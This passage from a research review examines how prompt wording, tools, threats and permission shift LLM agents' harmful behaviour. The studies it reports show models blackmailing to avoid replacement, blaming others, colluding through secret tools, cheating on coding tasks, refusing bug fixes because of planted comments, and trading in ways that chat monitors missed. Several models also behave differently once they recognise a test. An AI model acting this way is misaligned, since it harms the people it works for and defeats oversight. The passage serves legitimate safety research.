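The list also limited what agents could say afterwards. When agents had struck without asking permission, Xu and colleagues told them that somebody was investigating and offered four replies: admitting it, denying it, being vague or blaming another party. GPT-4o chose one of the three deceptive replies 43.7% of the time when a superior asked and 70.6% when the International Court of Justice did. In most cases, the models' most common deception was blaming another party, but the experimenters had supplied that option.

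Newer models also had nuclear options in Payne's war games, where they often used nuclear weapons, and in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, where they rarely did. Neither result shows how these models would behave in Xu and colleagues' scenarios, which had different objectives and rules.

### Having tools in view

An agent with a harmful tool usually also has a prompt that tells it to act. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of the tool from that of the prompt. They tested eight open-weight models in five conditions, using harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each request with the tools needed to carry it out. The averages below weight the models equally.

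| What the prompt contained | Average refusal rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only, no tools | 92% | 73%, 100% |
| A system prompt encouraging tool use, but no tools | 94% | 81%, 99% |
| Tools, with a request to answer in words | 77% | 55%, 89% |
| The same, but the system prompt also said to call a tool | 69% | 40%, 85% |
| Tools and an instruction to carry out the request | 53% | 10%, 79% |

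Mentioning tools without supplying any had little effect on the refusal rate. Supplying them lowered the rate by about 16 percentage points compared with plain conversation, even though the prompt asked for an answer in words. An instruction to act lowered it by about another 24 points. The drop from supplying tools appeared in all eight models, ranging from 6 points in Gemma 4 12B to 39 in Llama 3.1 8B.

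The size of the drop is uncertain because the scoring method changed when the tools were added. A model judge scored the conversations, but in the conditions with tools, Rodríguez and colleagues looked for calls to the tools that the harmful request needed. If they counted every answer without such a call as a refusal, a model that explained in words how to do the harm would have been scored as safe, and the true drop would be larger. But a call can be an innocent-looking early step in a harmful task, and counting it as full compliance would exaggerate the drop. Scoring the calls and the written answers together in every condition would settle this.

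The models still seem to have detected harm when tools were present, since Rodríguez and colleagues could read the harmfulness of a request from the models' internal activity. But at the same measured level of harmfulness, the models were less likely to refuse. Refusals were also easier to break when tools were present, both with text designed to defeat them and by weakening the internal activity linked to refusal.

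This result gives developers a reason to test a military agent with its tools attached, because the same model may refuse more in conversation. It is not evidence of a weapons effect, since the tools fitted the request and a model could have responded to what they made possible or to the hint that the developer wanted the task done. Each prompt with tools also included seven generic ones, and having any tools may make a model more inclined to act. A condition with only the generic tools would show how much of the drop in refusals depends on the harmful ones.

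### Descriptions that recommend or warn

The wording of a tool's description can also change which of two otherwise identical tools a model chooses. Faghih and colleagues took tasks that needed a single tool, added a copy of it, and edited only the copy's description. In one edit, they described the copy as "the most effective function for this purpose" and added that it "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of almost 7.5 to 1. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the ratio was over 7.8 to 1.

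On the strict definition, this is not a framing effect, because "most effective" is a factual claim and "should be called whenever possible" is an instruction. Each also worked alone, though less well. In GPT-4.1, the claim gave a ratio of 4.4 to 1 and the instruction gave 3.0 to 1. Saying that the tool was "actively maintained", another factual claim, raised GPT-4.1's ratio to 4.3 to 1.

Changing the tone of the tool descriptions, the closest thing to a pure change of wording, had little effect. Across ten models, tools with a professional tone had a correct usage rate of 46.6%, against 44.0% for the originals, and a casual tone gave nearly the same result. The order of the tools had a much larger effect. When two tools had the same description, GPT-4.1 used the one listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%, so Faghih and colleagues tested every pair in both orders.

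Faghih and colleagues always gave the models a job that the tool could do, so the models only had to choose which copy to use. A model that prefers the better-advertised copy won't necessarily use a tool when the job doesn't call for it. The researchers also edited only the tools' descriptions, apart from adding a 1 or a 2 to the names to distinguish the copies.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) came closer to testing harmful choices, because its agents could refuse a tool without penalty. Four agents competed either in *Liar's Bar*, a bluffing card game, or in *Cleanup*, where players harvest apples but also need somebody to keep a river clean. The experimenters offered one agent either a secret channel for messages to a partner or secret strategic hints for the pair. In the basic offer, they told the agent that the tool was secret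 and unfair to the others.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then reworded the offer but kept the same tools. Each pair in the table gives the acceptance rate for the secret channel, then for the secret hints.

| Wording of the offer | Qwen 2.5 72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
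| Openly secret and unfair | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Without the label "unfair" | 0%, 86% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Without naming the game's designer as the source | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 52%, 100% |
| Neutral, without unfairness or adversarial language | 58%, 90% | 100%, 49% | 100%, 100% |
| With ethical concerns raised | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

If adversarial language had any effect on these models, it made them more cautious. Claude still refused when only the unfairness label was removed, but accepted when the other adversarial wording was removed too. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer. This resembles the drone-image tests, where models were more cautious when the prompt made the task's military nature clear. But the neutral offer also omitted the fact that the tool would put others at a disadvantage, so the models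 may have been responding to the missing information rather than the change in wording. Testing an offer that states the disadvantage neutrally would separate the two explanations.

The row about the designer is the best evidence here that a tool can work as a hint. An offer from the game's designer suggests that using the tool is part of the game. When the offer was not attributed to the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate for the secret channel fell by almost half, and the small Qwen 2.5 7B's rate fell from 100% to zero. Most other models' rates did not change, perhaps because they already accepted or refused every time.

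The agent's objective also mattered for GPT-4.1. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, the model accepted the secret hints only 14% of the time, though it still always took the channel. All eight open-weight models accepted or refused exactly as before.

Accepting the tools changed play in *Liar's Bar*, which Zeng and Rudzicz ran with four small models. Players with a secret channel challenged 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6%, and their average score per game roughly tripled. In nearly three quarters of their secret messages, they agreed not to challenge each other.

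### Names in a codebase

The evidence on names alone comes from programming. In *Prefixing names with secure makes agents write*, a 2026 post linked on LessWrong, the research group Antimemetic AI describes having coding agents build a document management system and then extend it twice. A fresh agent did each step, with only the existing code for context. The experimenters varied only the prefix of four function names, using "secure_", "safe_", "unsafe_", "energetic_", "lazy_" or no special prefix, and ran each version three times.

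In all three "secure_" runs, the agents added password fields and protected the passwords with hashing, a standard way of scrambling them. They did this in none of the other 15 runs, and no prompt mentioned passwords or logins. If the prefix made no difference, the chance that three such runs out of 18 would all fall in the "secure_" group is 1 in 816. That figure overstates the evidence if the experimenters noticed the passwords only afterwards, since code has many features and some will occur only in one group by chance. Still, password protection is what one would expect the word "secure" to produce.

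Agents also copied the prefixes into new names. An agent that saw "secure_create_user" named a new function "secure_upload_document". Agents usually did not use the prefix in new sections of the project with a different structure, but they carried "energetic_" over in two runs out of three. A prefix can therefore stay in use after the agent that first read it has finished, as the old reasons did in the *Civilization V* replays.

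The "secure_" result looks more like a hint than an association, since a human programmer who joined a project full of functions with that prefix would also conclude that the owner cared about security. "Energetic_" has no common technical meaning, yet the agents in those runs wrote more code for background tasks. This suggests that a word can influence what an agent builds even when it contains no clear instruction, though three runs are too few to establish this.

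In a funding application, *Emergent misalignment and memetic replication in multi agent codebases*, Antimemetic AI's founders, Jonathan Eicher and Rafael Irgolič, report that comments placed in code made some agents refuse to fix bugs and cut performance by about 55%. They do not say which models they used or how many runs they did, so the figure deserves little weight.

None of these words was military, and the functions were part of the project the agents were extending. An agent has to think about "secure_create_user" when building on it, but can ignore an irrelevant weapon in its tool list.

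### Testing a weapon-named tool with no use

The delivery agent could provide the missing test. Its job and three original actions would stay the same, but some versions would add a fourth tool that compresses delivery reports more than a year old and doesn't help with the trucks.

| Version | Name of the fourth tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | Nothing |
| Neutral | "ledger_archive" | Compresses old reports |
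| Vivid but not martial | "volcano_archive" | Compresses old reports |
| Martial | "warhead_archive" | Compresses old reports |

The tool's description and arguments would be identical in the last three versions, and its place in the list would vary at random. The main outcome would be how often the agent closes the road. Comparing the absent and neutral versions would show the effect of adding a tool, and comparing the martial version with the neutral and vivid ones would show the effect of the name. Experimenters would record calls to the archive tool separately, because compressing reports unnecessarily is a sign of distraction rather than aggression.

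Each version would need many names, in case "warhead" has its own quirks. Suppose the agent closes the road in 12% of neutral runs, and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 17%. If all runs were independent, each version would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.17 × 0.83) / 0.05² ≈ 774 runs.

With 20 runs per name and a correlation of 0.05 between runs that share a name, the design effect is 1.95. Each version would then need about 1,500 runs spread over 75 names. Seventy-five is a large number of weapon names, but several could share a root, such as "missile" and "missile_launcher", if the analysis treated them as related.

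A further version should include a tool that can disable trucks but has a dull name, such as "vehicle_control", to check that the scenario can show an effect at all. If the agent uses that tool on the second team but ignores "warhead_archive", then in this scenario it is responding to what a tool can do rather than to its name. In half of the runs of every version, the second team could have blocked the road the day before, because the men in the 1967 experiment gave more shocks near guns only if somebody had provoked them.

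If the martial names did increase road closures, the agent might have taken them as a sign that it worked for an army and should act like it. To check this, the experimenters could repeat the test with a sentence in every version saying that the tool names are arbitrary product names and that the company is civilian. If the increase disappeared, that would suggest the agent had been inferring its role from the names, while an increase that remained would be the first good reason to think that a weapon's name can affect an agent by association alone.

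## Threats, competition and permission separated

A military prompt often contains a rival, a threat to the agent or permission to use harmful means, as well as military words. Researchers can separate these elements by ablation, adding or removing one at a time to see which changes behaviour. In the ablations described here, a rule that could eliminate the agent and permission to use harmful means raised harmful behaviour, while harsh language had no clear effect. None of these ablations tested military vocabulary itself.

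### Adding and removing parts of a prompt

Suppose a developer's prompt describes the delivery agent's neighbours as rivals, threatens to replace the agent if the trucks are late, and lets it close the road without asking. If the agent then closes the road more often than with a plain prompt, any of the three additions could be responsible. To find out which, an experimenter can add them to the plain prompt one at a time, or remove them from the full prompt one at a time.

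The two methods can give different results because some elements work only in combination. If the agent closes the road only when it has both a threat and permission, adding either to the plain prompt has no effect, while removing either from the full prompt removes the whole effect. Testing every combination (a factorial experiment) avoids this problem, but the number of prompts doubles with each added element, from eight for three elements to 16 for four. Adding the elements one at a time in a fixed order takes fewer prompts, but the apparent effect of each element then depends on which ones came before it.

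### A market for memes

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used both stacking and a partial factorial experiment. Ten models played investors in internet memes. In each round, the agent read a news article and an online discussion about a real event, then chose a meme and a Reddit community to post it in. It earned points, called karma, based on the meme's popularity and how well it suited the community. One of the available memes was always harmful, for example because it used slurs, mocked a disability or presented a false claim as fact. The memes had no labels, but the prompt included a warning that edgy or offensive ones had a 30% chance of removal, which would reduce the agent's karma.

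The main outcome was the share of rounds in which the agent chose a harmful meme, but this measure is broad. Sakib and colleagues sorted 380 of these choices by hand and judged 152 of the memes genuinely harmful and the other 228 merely edgy.

In the normal condition, the agent had to increase its karma from 15,000 to 25,000. The desperation prompt doubled the target to 50,000 and set a threshold for elimination from the game. It also described a losing streak and attributed it to the agent's caution. The table shows how often each model chose a harmful meme.

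| Model | Normal | Desperation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 31.3% | 57.6% | +26.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.1% | 60.9% | +21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.1% | 44.8% | +18.7 |
| Mistral Large | 37.9% | 55.2% | +17.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 44.4% | +14.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.4% | 84.9% | +12.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.5% | 56.9% | +11.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.8% | 89.6% | +10.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% | 45.5% | +8.0 |
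| Mistral Small | 31.0% | 37.9% | +6.9 |

The average increase was 14.8 percentage points. If the prompt had no effect, all ten models would move in the same direction only about one time in 500. The figures for individual models are less certain. Sakib and colleagues report using 98 events, but most of the rates match whole-number counts out of 23 to 33 decisions (GPT-5.1's match 9 and 14 out of 23), so some may be based on only a few dozen decisions.

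The agents chose harmful memes at the higher rate from the first rounds and did not choose them more often as losses mounted. This suggests that they were responding to the prompt and not to their experience in the game.

### Taking the desperation prompt apart

Sakib and colleagues then added the elements of the desperation prompt cumulatively for three of the models. The table shows the percentage-point change from the normal condition at each step.

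| Prompt | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher target | +6.7 | +9.6 | +11.5 | +9.3 |
| And elimination | +16.7 | +34.6 | +36.5 | +29.3 |
| And a losing history | −2.8 | +34.6 | +11.5 | +14.4 |
| And blame | +6.7 | +34.6 | +11.5 | +17.6 |

The threat of elimination added 20 points to the average, and the losing history and blame did not raise it further. The apparent drop after the history was added may be partly chance, since the results were unstable. For example, the full desperation prompt raised GPT-5.1's rate by 21.7 points in the main experiment but by only 6.7 here.

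A second experiment on the same three models was better controlled. It used 33 events and kept the starting balance, the order of events and the random removals the same in every condition.

| Change to the prompt | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Higher target, no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Elimination rule in calm language | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
| Aggressive wording added to the elimination rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |
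| Threatening language alone | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Aggressive instruction to maximise karma alone | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |

Here the higher target had no detectable effect, which casts doubt on the 9.3-point effect in the first experiment. The elimination rule raised harmful choices even when worded calmly, and adding aggressive language had little further effect. GPT-5.1's rate of harmful choices fell from 27.3% to 15.2% under the instruction to maximise karma, even though that instruction included the words "Aggressively pursue the highest-scoring choices available".

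This is good evidence that harsh wording is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. The interval for aggressive wording includes an effect as large as the elimination rule's. The two estimates differ by about 7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12, so the experiment does not establish that the rule matters more than the wording.

Under the strict definition, the elimination rule does not produce a framing effect because it changes the rules. But the payoffs did not justify the agents' response. The best harmful meme earned only about 5% more than the best harmless one if it stayed up, and removal deducted about 3,800 karma. In the published example of the desperation prompt, the agent has 13,240 karma and the threshold is 10,000, so a single removal would have eliminated it. The agents could not see the payoffs, and Sakib and colleagues think the agents overestimated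 what edgy memes would earn.

The effect also does not seem to depend on self-preservation. When the models advised a client under the same pressure, they recommended harmful memes 9.1 points more often than they had chosen them for themselves. A threat to survival does not always make agents behave worse, since the hunger prompt increased cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament in which all ten agents saw one another's scores on a leaderboard. The average rate of harmful choices was 46%, compared with 43% in the normal condition and 58% under desperation. Four models, including GPT-5.1, chose harmful memes less often in the tournament than in the normal condition. The comparison is loose because the tournament also penalised agents for posting in the same community, but it gives no sign that rivalry alone affects agents as strongly as the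 desperation prompt.

### Threats and permission in a simulated company

The best-known test of threats to an agent is the blackmail scenario that Thomson used to test the sentences about working independently. Anthropic introduced it in 2025 and tested 16 models. In the main version, the executive who was having an affair was about to replace the agent, and the company was abandoning the agent's goal of serving American interests. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and most of the other models did so in more than half.

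Anthropic then removed the conflict over goals but kept the threat of replacement. Other researchers repeated this comparison in 2026 with smaller models and with DeepSeek Chat. The first three rows below come from the original experiment and the rest from the repetitions. Each rate is based on about 100 runs.

| Model | Goal conflict and threat | Threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
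| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 1% |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 0% |

No model in the original experiment blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a goal conflict. In Gemma and Ministral, a goal conflict alone also produced no blackmail. The threat and the goal conflict therefore worked together in these models, so Gemma's 28% can't be divided between them. But in Claude Opus 4, the threat alone was almost enough.

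The 2026 repetitions also tested permission by adding a short passage to the system prompt. The passage told the agent to use all available information, including personal information about important people, and stated that "All strategies are acceptable". Blackmail rose from 18% to 68% in Ministral 8B and from 28% to 61% in Gemma 3 12B. With 100 runs per condition, these increases are too large to be due to chance. Adding a safety instruction instead lowered the rates to 8% and 15%.

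Besides giving permission, the passage pointed towards the affair by mentioning personal information, and it ended by telling the agent not to hold back. An ablation of the passage could show whether "All strategies are acceptable" would have been enough by itself. The passage had little or no effect on three other small models, whose blackmail rates stayed at 0% or 1%. One of them, Llama 3 8B, produced incoherent answers, so its zero is uninformative. Another, Qwen 2.5 7B, leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs in a different scenario without any added permission, so its zero for blackmail was not a sign of general restraint.

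A follow-up tested 22 models and added scenarios in which the model could leak documents or let a trapped executive die. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved harmfully in at most 1% of runs in every condition they were tested in, including those with the permissive passage. Among other recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro used blackmail in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 94%. A safety instruction lowered the rate from 94% to 73% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 95% to 10% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

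The low rates may partly reflect evaluation awareness. In the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. In Anthropic's original experiment, when Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being evaluated. The newer models may be less willing to blackmail, or they may recognise a scenario that is now well known.

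### Rules, fines and a manager's permission

The blackmail scenario is extreme, but permission also matters in routine work. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system. An employee asked which of five suppliers to use for printer toner. The two suppliers with an environmental certificate charged at least $5,200, and the others charged about $3,000. The system prompt mentioned a state regulation on such purchases, and picking a certified supplier counted as compliance. Most figures below come from 25 runs per model and condition.

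| Change to the prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|
| The regulation "requires" certified suppliers | 98% on average |
| The same, plus an unlikely fine of $2,400 | 84% on average; Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% |
| A notice that a regulation exists, with no fine | 70% on average |
| Notice and small fine, plus news that another office was fined | Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 8% to 92%, Gemini 3 Flash from 12% to 80% |
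| Notice, plus a manager's permission to use any supplier | 0% in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine |
| Notice and small fine, plus an urgent deadline | 9% or less in every model |

News that another office had escaped an audit had less effect. It significantly lowered compliance in only two models, Nemotron by 41 points and Grok by 28.

According to Okamoto and colleagues, a small fine turns a prohibition into a price that people can choose to pay. Economists found this effect at a nursery, where more parents collected their children late after the nursery began fining them for it. The expected fine was well below the extra cost of a certified supplier, so an agent that only minimised cost would have broken the rule.

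Several of these changes altered more than wording. The notice said that a regulation covered such purchases, but not that the agent had to use a certified supplier. The urgent message said that the certified suppliers' delivery times of seven to eight days were "too long for this one", which ruled out both of them. The result so far shows that agents put a user's delivery requirement ahead of a vaguely stated rule, not that an urgent tone makes them break rules. Under this pressure, an instruction to follow the law regardless of what users asked restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash, while compliance in five models stayed below 10%.

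Changing a single verb in the regulation came closer to changing only the wording. With no fine, Grok complied in 100% of runs when the regulation "expects" certified suppliers and in 8% when it "recommends" them. DeepSeek V3.2's compliance fell from 96% to 78%, while GPT-OSS-120B complied in every run with all seven verbs tested. People are free to ignore a recommendation, so the models that complied less often with "recommends" were arguably reading the rule correctly.

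The word used for the penalty had a less consistent effect. With a medium fine, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the prompt called it a "fine" and 28% when it called it a "charge". But it complied 60% of the time with "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial as "charge", and the gap between "fine" and "charge" disappeared at the smallest and largest amounts.

### Consequences for martial prompts

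If permission and threats explain most of the change in behaviour, replacing "commander" with "coordinator" may do little to make a prompt safer. Removing "at any cost" or stating which actions need approval would then help more. The wargame results are consistent with this, since explicit objectives seemed to matter there too.

Military vocabulary could still matter by implying threats, competition or permission. "Weapons free", for example, permits a unit to fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. An "order" also sounds more binding than a "request", and the results for "expects" and "recommends" show that some models respond strongly to that kind of difference.

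The direct test is a factorial experiment that adds a threat to the four-prompt comparison suggested for "win at any cost". The civilian and martial prompts would use identical plain wording for the permission ("You may close the road without asking anyone") and for the threat ("The company will replace you if the trucks are late"). The table shows invented rates at which the delivery agent closes the road.

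| Added sentences | Civilian wording | Martial wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 13% |
| Threat | 20% | 21% |
| Permission | 30% | 32% |
| Threat and permission | 45% | 46% |

Military vocabulary adds between 1 and 2 points in each row, and the plain sentences account for nearly all the rest of the 34-point difference between the plain civilian prompt and the full martial one. An experimenter who compared only those two prompts might attribute the difference to the military language. If the last martial figure were 65% instead, vocabulary would matter mainly when the agent also faced a threat and had permission.

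Showing that an effect is small takes many runs. With m independent runs of each version, the margin of error for the average effect of vocabulary is

1.96 × √(1.47 / 16m),

where 1.47 is the sum of p(1 − p) over the eight rates. A margin of 3 points requires about 390 runs of each version, or some 3,100 in total, and more if runs share wordings. Estimating how much permission changes the effect of vocabulary with the same precision takes four times as many.

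If military wording raised closures when neither sentence was present, the experimenter could add a rule to both versions that the agent must ask before closing the road. If the effect then disappeared, that would suggest the military wording had worked by implying permission. Implied permission would be harder to accept as the explanation if the wording still raised closures after the agent had been explicitly told to ask first.

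## Whether an effect needs arousal or identity

Someone who acts aggressively after seeing a weapon might do so because violent thoughts come to mind, because their body is aroused, or because the situation suggests a role. A language model has no body, but earlier words affect its later ones, it represents emotions as concepts, and it can play characters. Strengthening a model's internal activity related to desperation made it blackmail people more often, so an emotion-like effect does not need a body. But none of the studies described here traces an effect of military wording to any of these mechanisms, and findings about people are a poor guide to which one matters in a model.

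### How earlier words change later ones

A language model gives every possible next word a probability that depends on all the text before it. Changing the earlier text changes those probabilities, and this is the closest thing in a model to human priming. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, measure it as

log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | other prime),

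where P is the probability of a later sentence, the target, after an earlier one, the prime. The same formula works for single words. In an invented example, "attack" has a probability of 3% after a sentence about an enemy and 2% after one about a neighbour, so the priming effect is log(0.03 / 0.02), or about 0.41.

Priming could affect actions more directly in an agent than in a person, who can have a violent thought without acting on it. An agent acts by writing text such as "close_road", so anything that makes those words more probable also makes the action more probable. The size of the change depends on how probable the action already was. If martial wording multiplied the odds of closing the road by 1.35, a rate of 1% would rise only to 1.3%, 12% to 15.5%, and 50% to 57.4%. An effect of association should therefore be easiest to detect when the agent is close to undecided.

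There is good evidence that words prime other words in models. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, 12 experiments from the psychology of language. In one, the models read a list of sentences and then gave associations for ambiguous words such as "post", which can mean mail or a job. ChatGPT's answers fitted the job meaning 53% of the time if an earlier sentence had used "post" in that sense, and 33% otherwise. Vicuna's rates were 32% and 15%. When the earlier sentence used "job" instead of "post", neither model's increase was statistically significant, and "commander" is less closely related to "close the road" than "job" is to "post".

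Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, found that whether two words were closely related, loosely related or unrelated explained 29% of the variation in GPT-3's scores and 3% of the variation in students' reaction times. However, the two measures are very different. The students had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a real word, while the GPT-3 score compared the lists of numbers that represent each word, without the model reading one word after the other. Digutsch and Kosinski point out that larger effects were to be expected in GPT-3 because its measure is more direct and avoids human tiredness and inattention.

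Some word pairs with a stronger than average connection in GPT-3 had a weaker than average effect on people, or the reverse. GPT-3 connected "introvert" and "extrovert" much more strongly than average, but seeing "introvert" helped people recognise "extrovert" much less than average. People responded more than average to "mountain" followed by "top", which GPT-3 connected less than average. Words that prime aggression in people may therefore be a poor choice for testing a model.

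When repeating sentence structure, models also match people in some ways and show the opposite pattern in others. English speakers can say "gave the boy the ball" or "gave the ball to the boy", and tend to repeat whichever form they have just encountered, an effect called priming. Jumelet and colleagues found priming in several models, and as in people, it was stronger when the first sentence was more unusual. But people usually show some priming for both forms, while only 26% to 38% of the models' sentence pairs did so when the two sentences shared no words. The form that primed more strongly in the models usually primes less strongly in people. Repeating a preposition such as "to" greatly strengthened the effect in models but makes little difference in people.

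These experiments measured probabilities, but the effect also appears in what models write. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven models finish sentences and found that the models reused the structure of the previous sentence, especially when the new sentence continued the same story. This work shows that association can operate without a body, but none of it measured actions, so it leaves open whether association is strong enough to change what an agent does after thousands of words of instructions.

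### Steering towards desperation and calm

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average over all emotions to get a vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the emotion. The vectors also responded to situations that implied an emotion without naming it. For example, changing a painkiller dose in a user's message from safe to dangerous altered the emotions the model represented.

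They then steered the model by adding or subtracting these vectors as it worked. One test used a version of the blackmail scenario, and another used coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly but could cheat on. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in one blackmail scenario and one coding task at the same steering strength.

| Change to internal activity | Blackmail | Cheating |
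|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from desperation to about 70% with strong steering towards it. Desperation and calm had opposite effects, which would not be explained by a model simply behaving oddly under any large disturbance.

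The results for other emotions are less consistent with the idea that negative feelings cause aggression. Steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail. Steering slightly towards anger increased it, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model showed few moral doubts. If a martial prompt made a model more "angry", the effect on its behaviour would be hard to predict.

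Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results do not show that the model feels anything. Human emotions involve heart rate and hormones, which a model lacks. They also usually last for a while, whereas the emotion vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. The same vectors represented the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters. The model represents arousal as a concept, since its emotion vectors are arranged from calm to agitated much as human emotions are, but it has no bodily state of arousal.

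The steering experiment also changed the model's internal activity directly, so it does not show that words like "commander" or "enemy" would change it by a similar amount. The closest evidence comes from six versions of the blackmail prompt, where versions with more "desperate" activity before the model answered also led to more blackmail. This is only a correlation, and none of the prompts were chosen to test military language. The blackmail results also come from an early version of the model, because the released version recognised the test and so did not blackmail anyone.

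When steering towards desperation made the model cheat on the coding task in the table, the published transcript contained no sign of emotion. Someone looking for angry or frantic language could therefore miss an emotion-like cause. To detect one, an experimenter would have to measure the model's internal activity, which usually requires access to its weights.

### A silver trader under pressure

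*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), a working manuscript still under revision in November, tested both wording and internal states in one long task. Gemma 3 12B played a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation based on chats from a real price-fixing lawsuit. Each run covered 46 dated chats, including five days of trading. Six times, a trader at another bank, UBS, asked the agent to help push the price of silver up or down. Moving the price could trigger clients' stop-loss orders, which buy or sell automatically at a set price, and cost those clients money.

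UBS's messages came in five versions. The neutral version of the first request was "Can you help me push silver down?" The loss version added that both banks would be "underwater" if the price stayed up, and the gain version added that both would profit if it fell. The blame and credit versions also made the agent personally responsible for the loss or the profit, respectively. Each version was run ten times, which gave 60 requests per version. Margolin counted a trade in the direction UBS wanted as compliance, and later had the agent's messages graded for agreement.

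| UBS's wording | Traded as asked | Agreed in words at the same requests | Agreed in words on days without trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Loss | 25% | 33% | 80% |
| Gain | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Blame | 33% | 12% | 69% |
| Credit | 18% | 8% | 28% |

The increases in trading under loss, blame and credit wording were statistically significant, but the one under gain wording was not. On the strict definition, the result is not purely a framing effect, because the loss and blame versions also make a factual claim, that both banks would be losing money if the price stayed up. The claim seems to have been false for the agent. In a published example from the first request, its records showed no position in silver, so it would not have lost money if the price stayed up.

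The agent's immediate replies did not reliably predict its trades. It made the requested trade in response to 55 of the 300 requests, but its immediate reply agreed to only two of those. It agreed to 33 requests in total and did not make the trade in 31 of those cases. Part of this mismatch comes from the measure, which ignored later messages and counted silence as not agreeing. Even so, anyone monitoring only the chat would have missed most of the trades.

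Memos from the agent's own management reporting a $4 million loss or profit made the agent trade 10 to 19 times as much before the first chat of the day as a neutral memo did, but did not clearly make it more willing to help UBS. The memos also changed the reported results and threatened to close the desk or promised to expand it, so the comparison tested new facts as well as wording.

To study internal states, Margolin had the model read pages of emotional phrases about loss, gain, blame or credit, and recorded how its activity differed from when it read a neutral document. Margolin then added each difference to the model's activity without showing it the phrases. The table gives the results of adding the difference throughout whole runs, with 30 requests per state, and of adding it only during a single request at one saved moment, repeated ten times.

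| State added | Whole runs: refused in words | Whole runs: traded as asked | Single moment: sold as asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 13% | 1 of 10 |
| Random change of the same size | 0% | 17% | 0 of 10 |
| Loss | 100% | 7% | 9 of 10 |
| Blame | 100% | 0% | 9 of 10 |
| Gain | 7% | 33% | 10 of 10 |
| Credit | 30% | 30% | 9 of 10 |

Over whole runs, the loss and blame states had the opposite effect to loss and blame wording. The agent called the requests collusion, manipulation or a crime and said it would report UBS. In the single-moment test, every emotional state made it sell. Margolin suggests that the run's history explains the difference, because an agent that has refused once rereads its refusal at every later step. However, that test used only one point in one run, and each state had only five whole runs.

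The injected loss state and UBS's loss wording changed the model in almost unrelated directions. When Margolin added the direction that the wording produced, the probability of going along fell by 6.4 points compared with random changes, although the prediction in the plan was a rise. This counts against the idea that the wording worked through a single emotion-like state at the moment of decision.

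The earlier conversation seems to have mattered more than the latest message. With neutral wording throughout, the average probability of trading as asked was 18%. Changing only UBS's latest message to one of the other wordings raised it to between 25% and 30%, while changing only the earlier conversation raised it to 41% on average. The earlier conversation included the agent's own replies, and when Margolin replaced all of them with scripted agreement, the probability rose by about 15 points. Old reasoning had a similar influence in the *Civilization V* replays. Both effects can be explained without a lasting mood.

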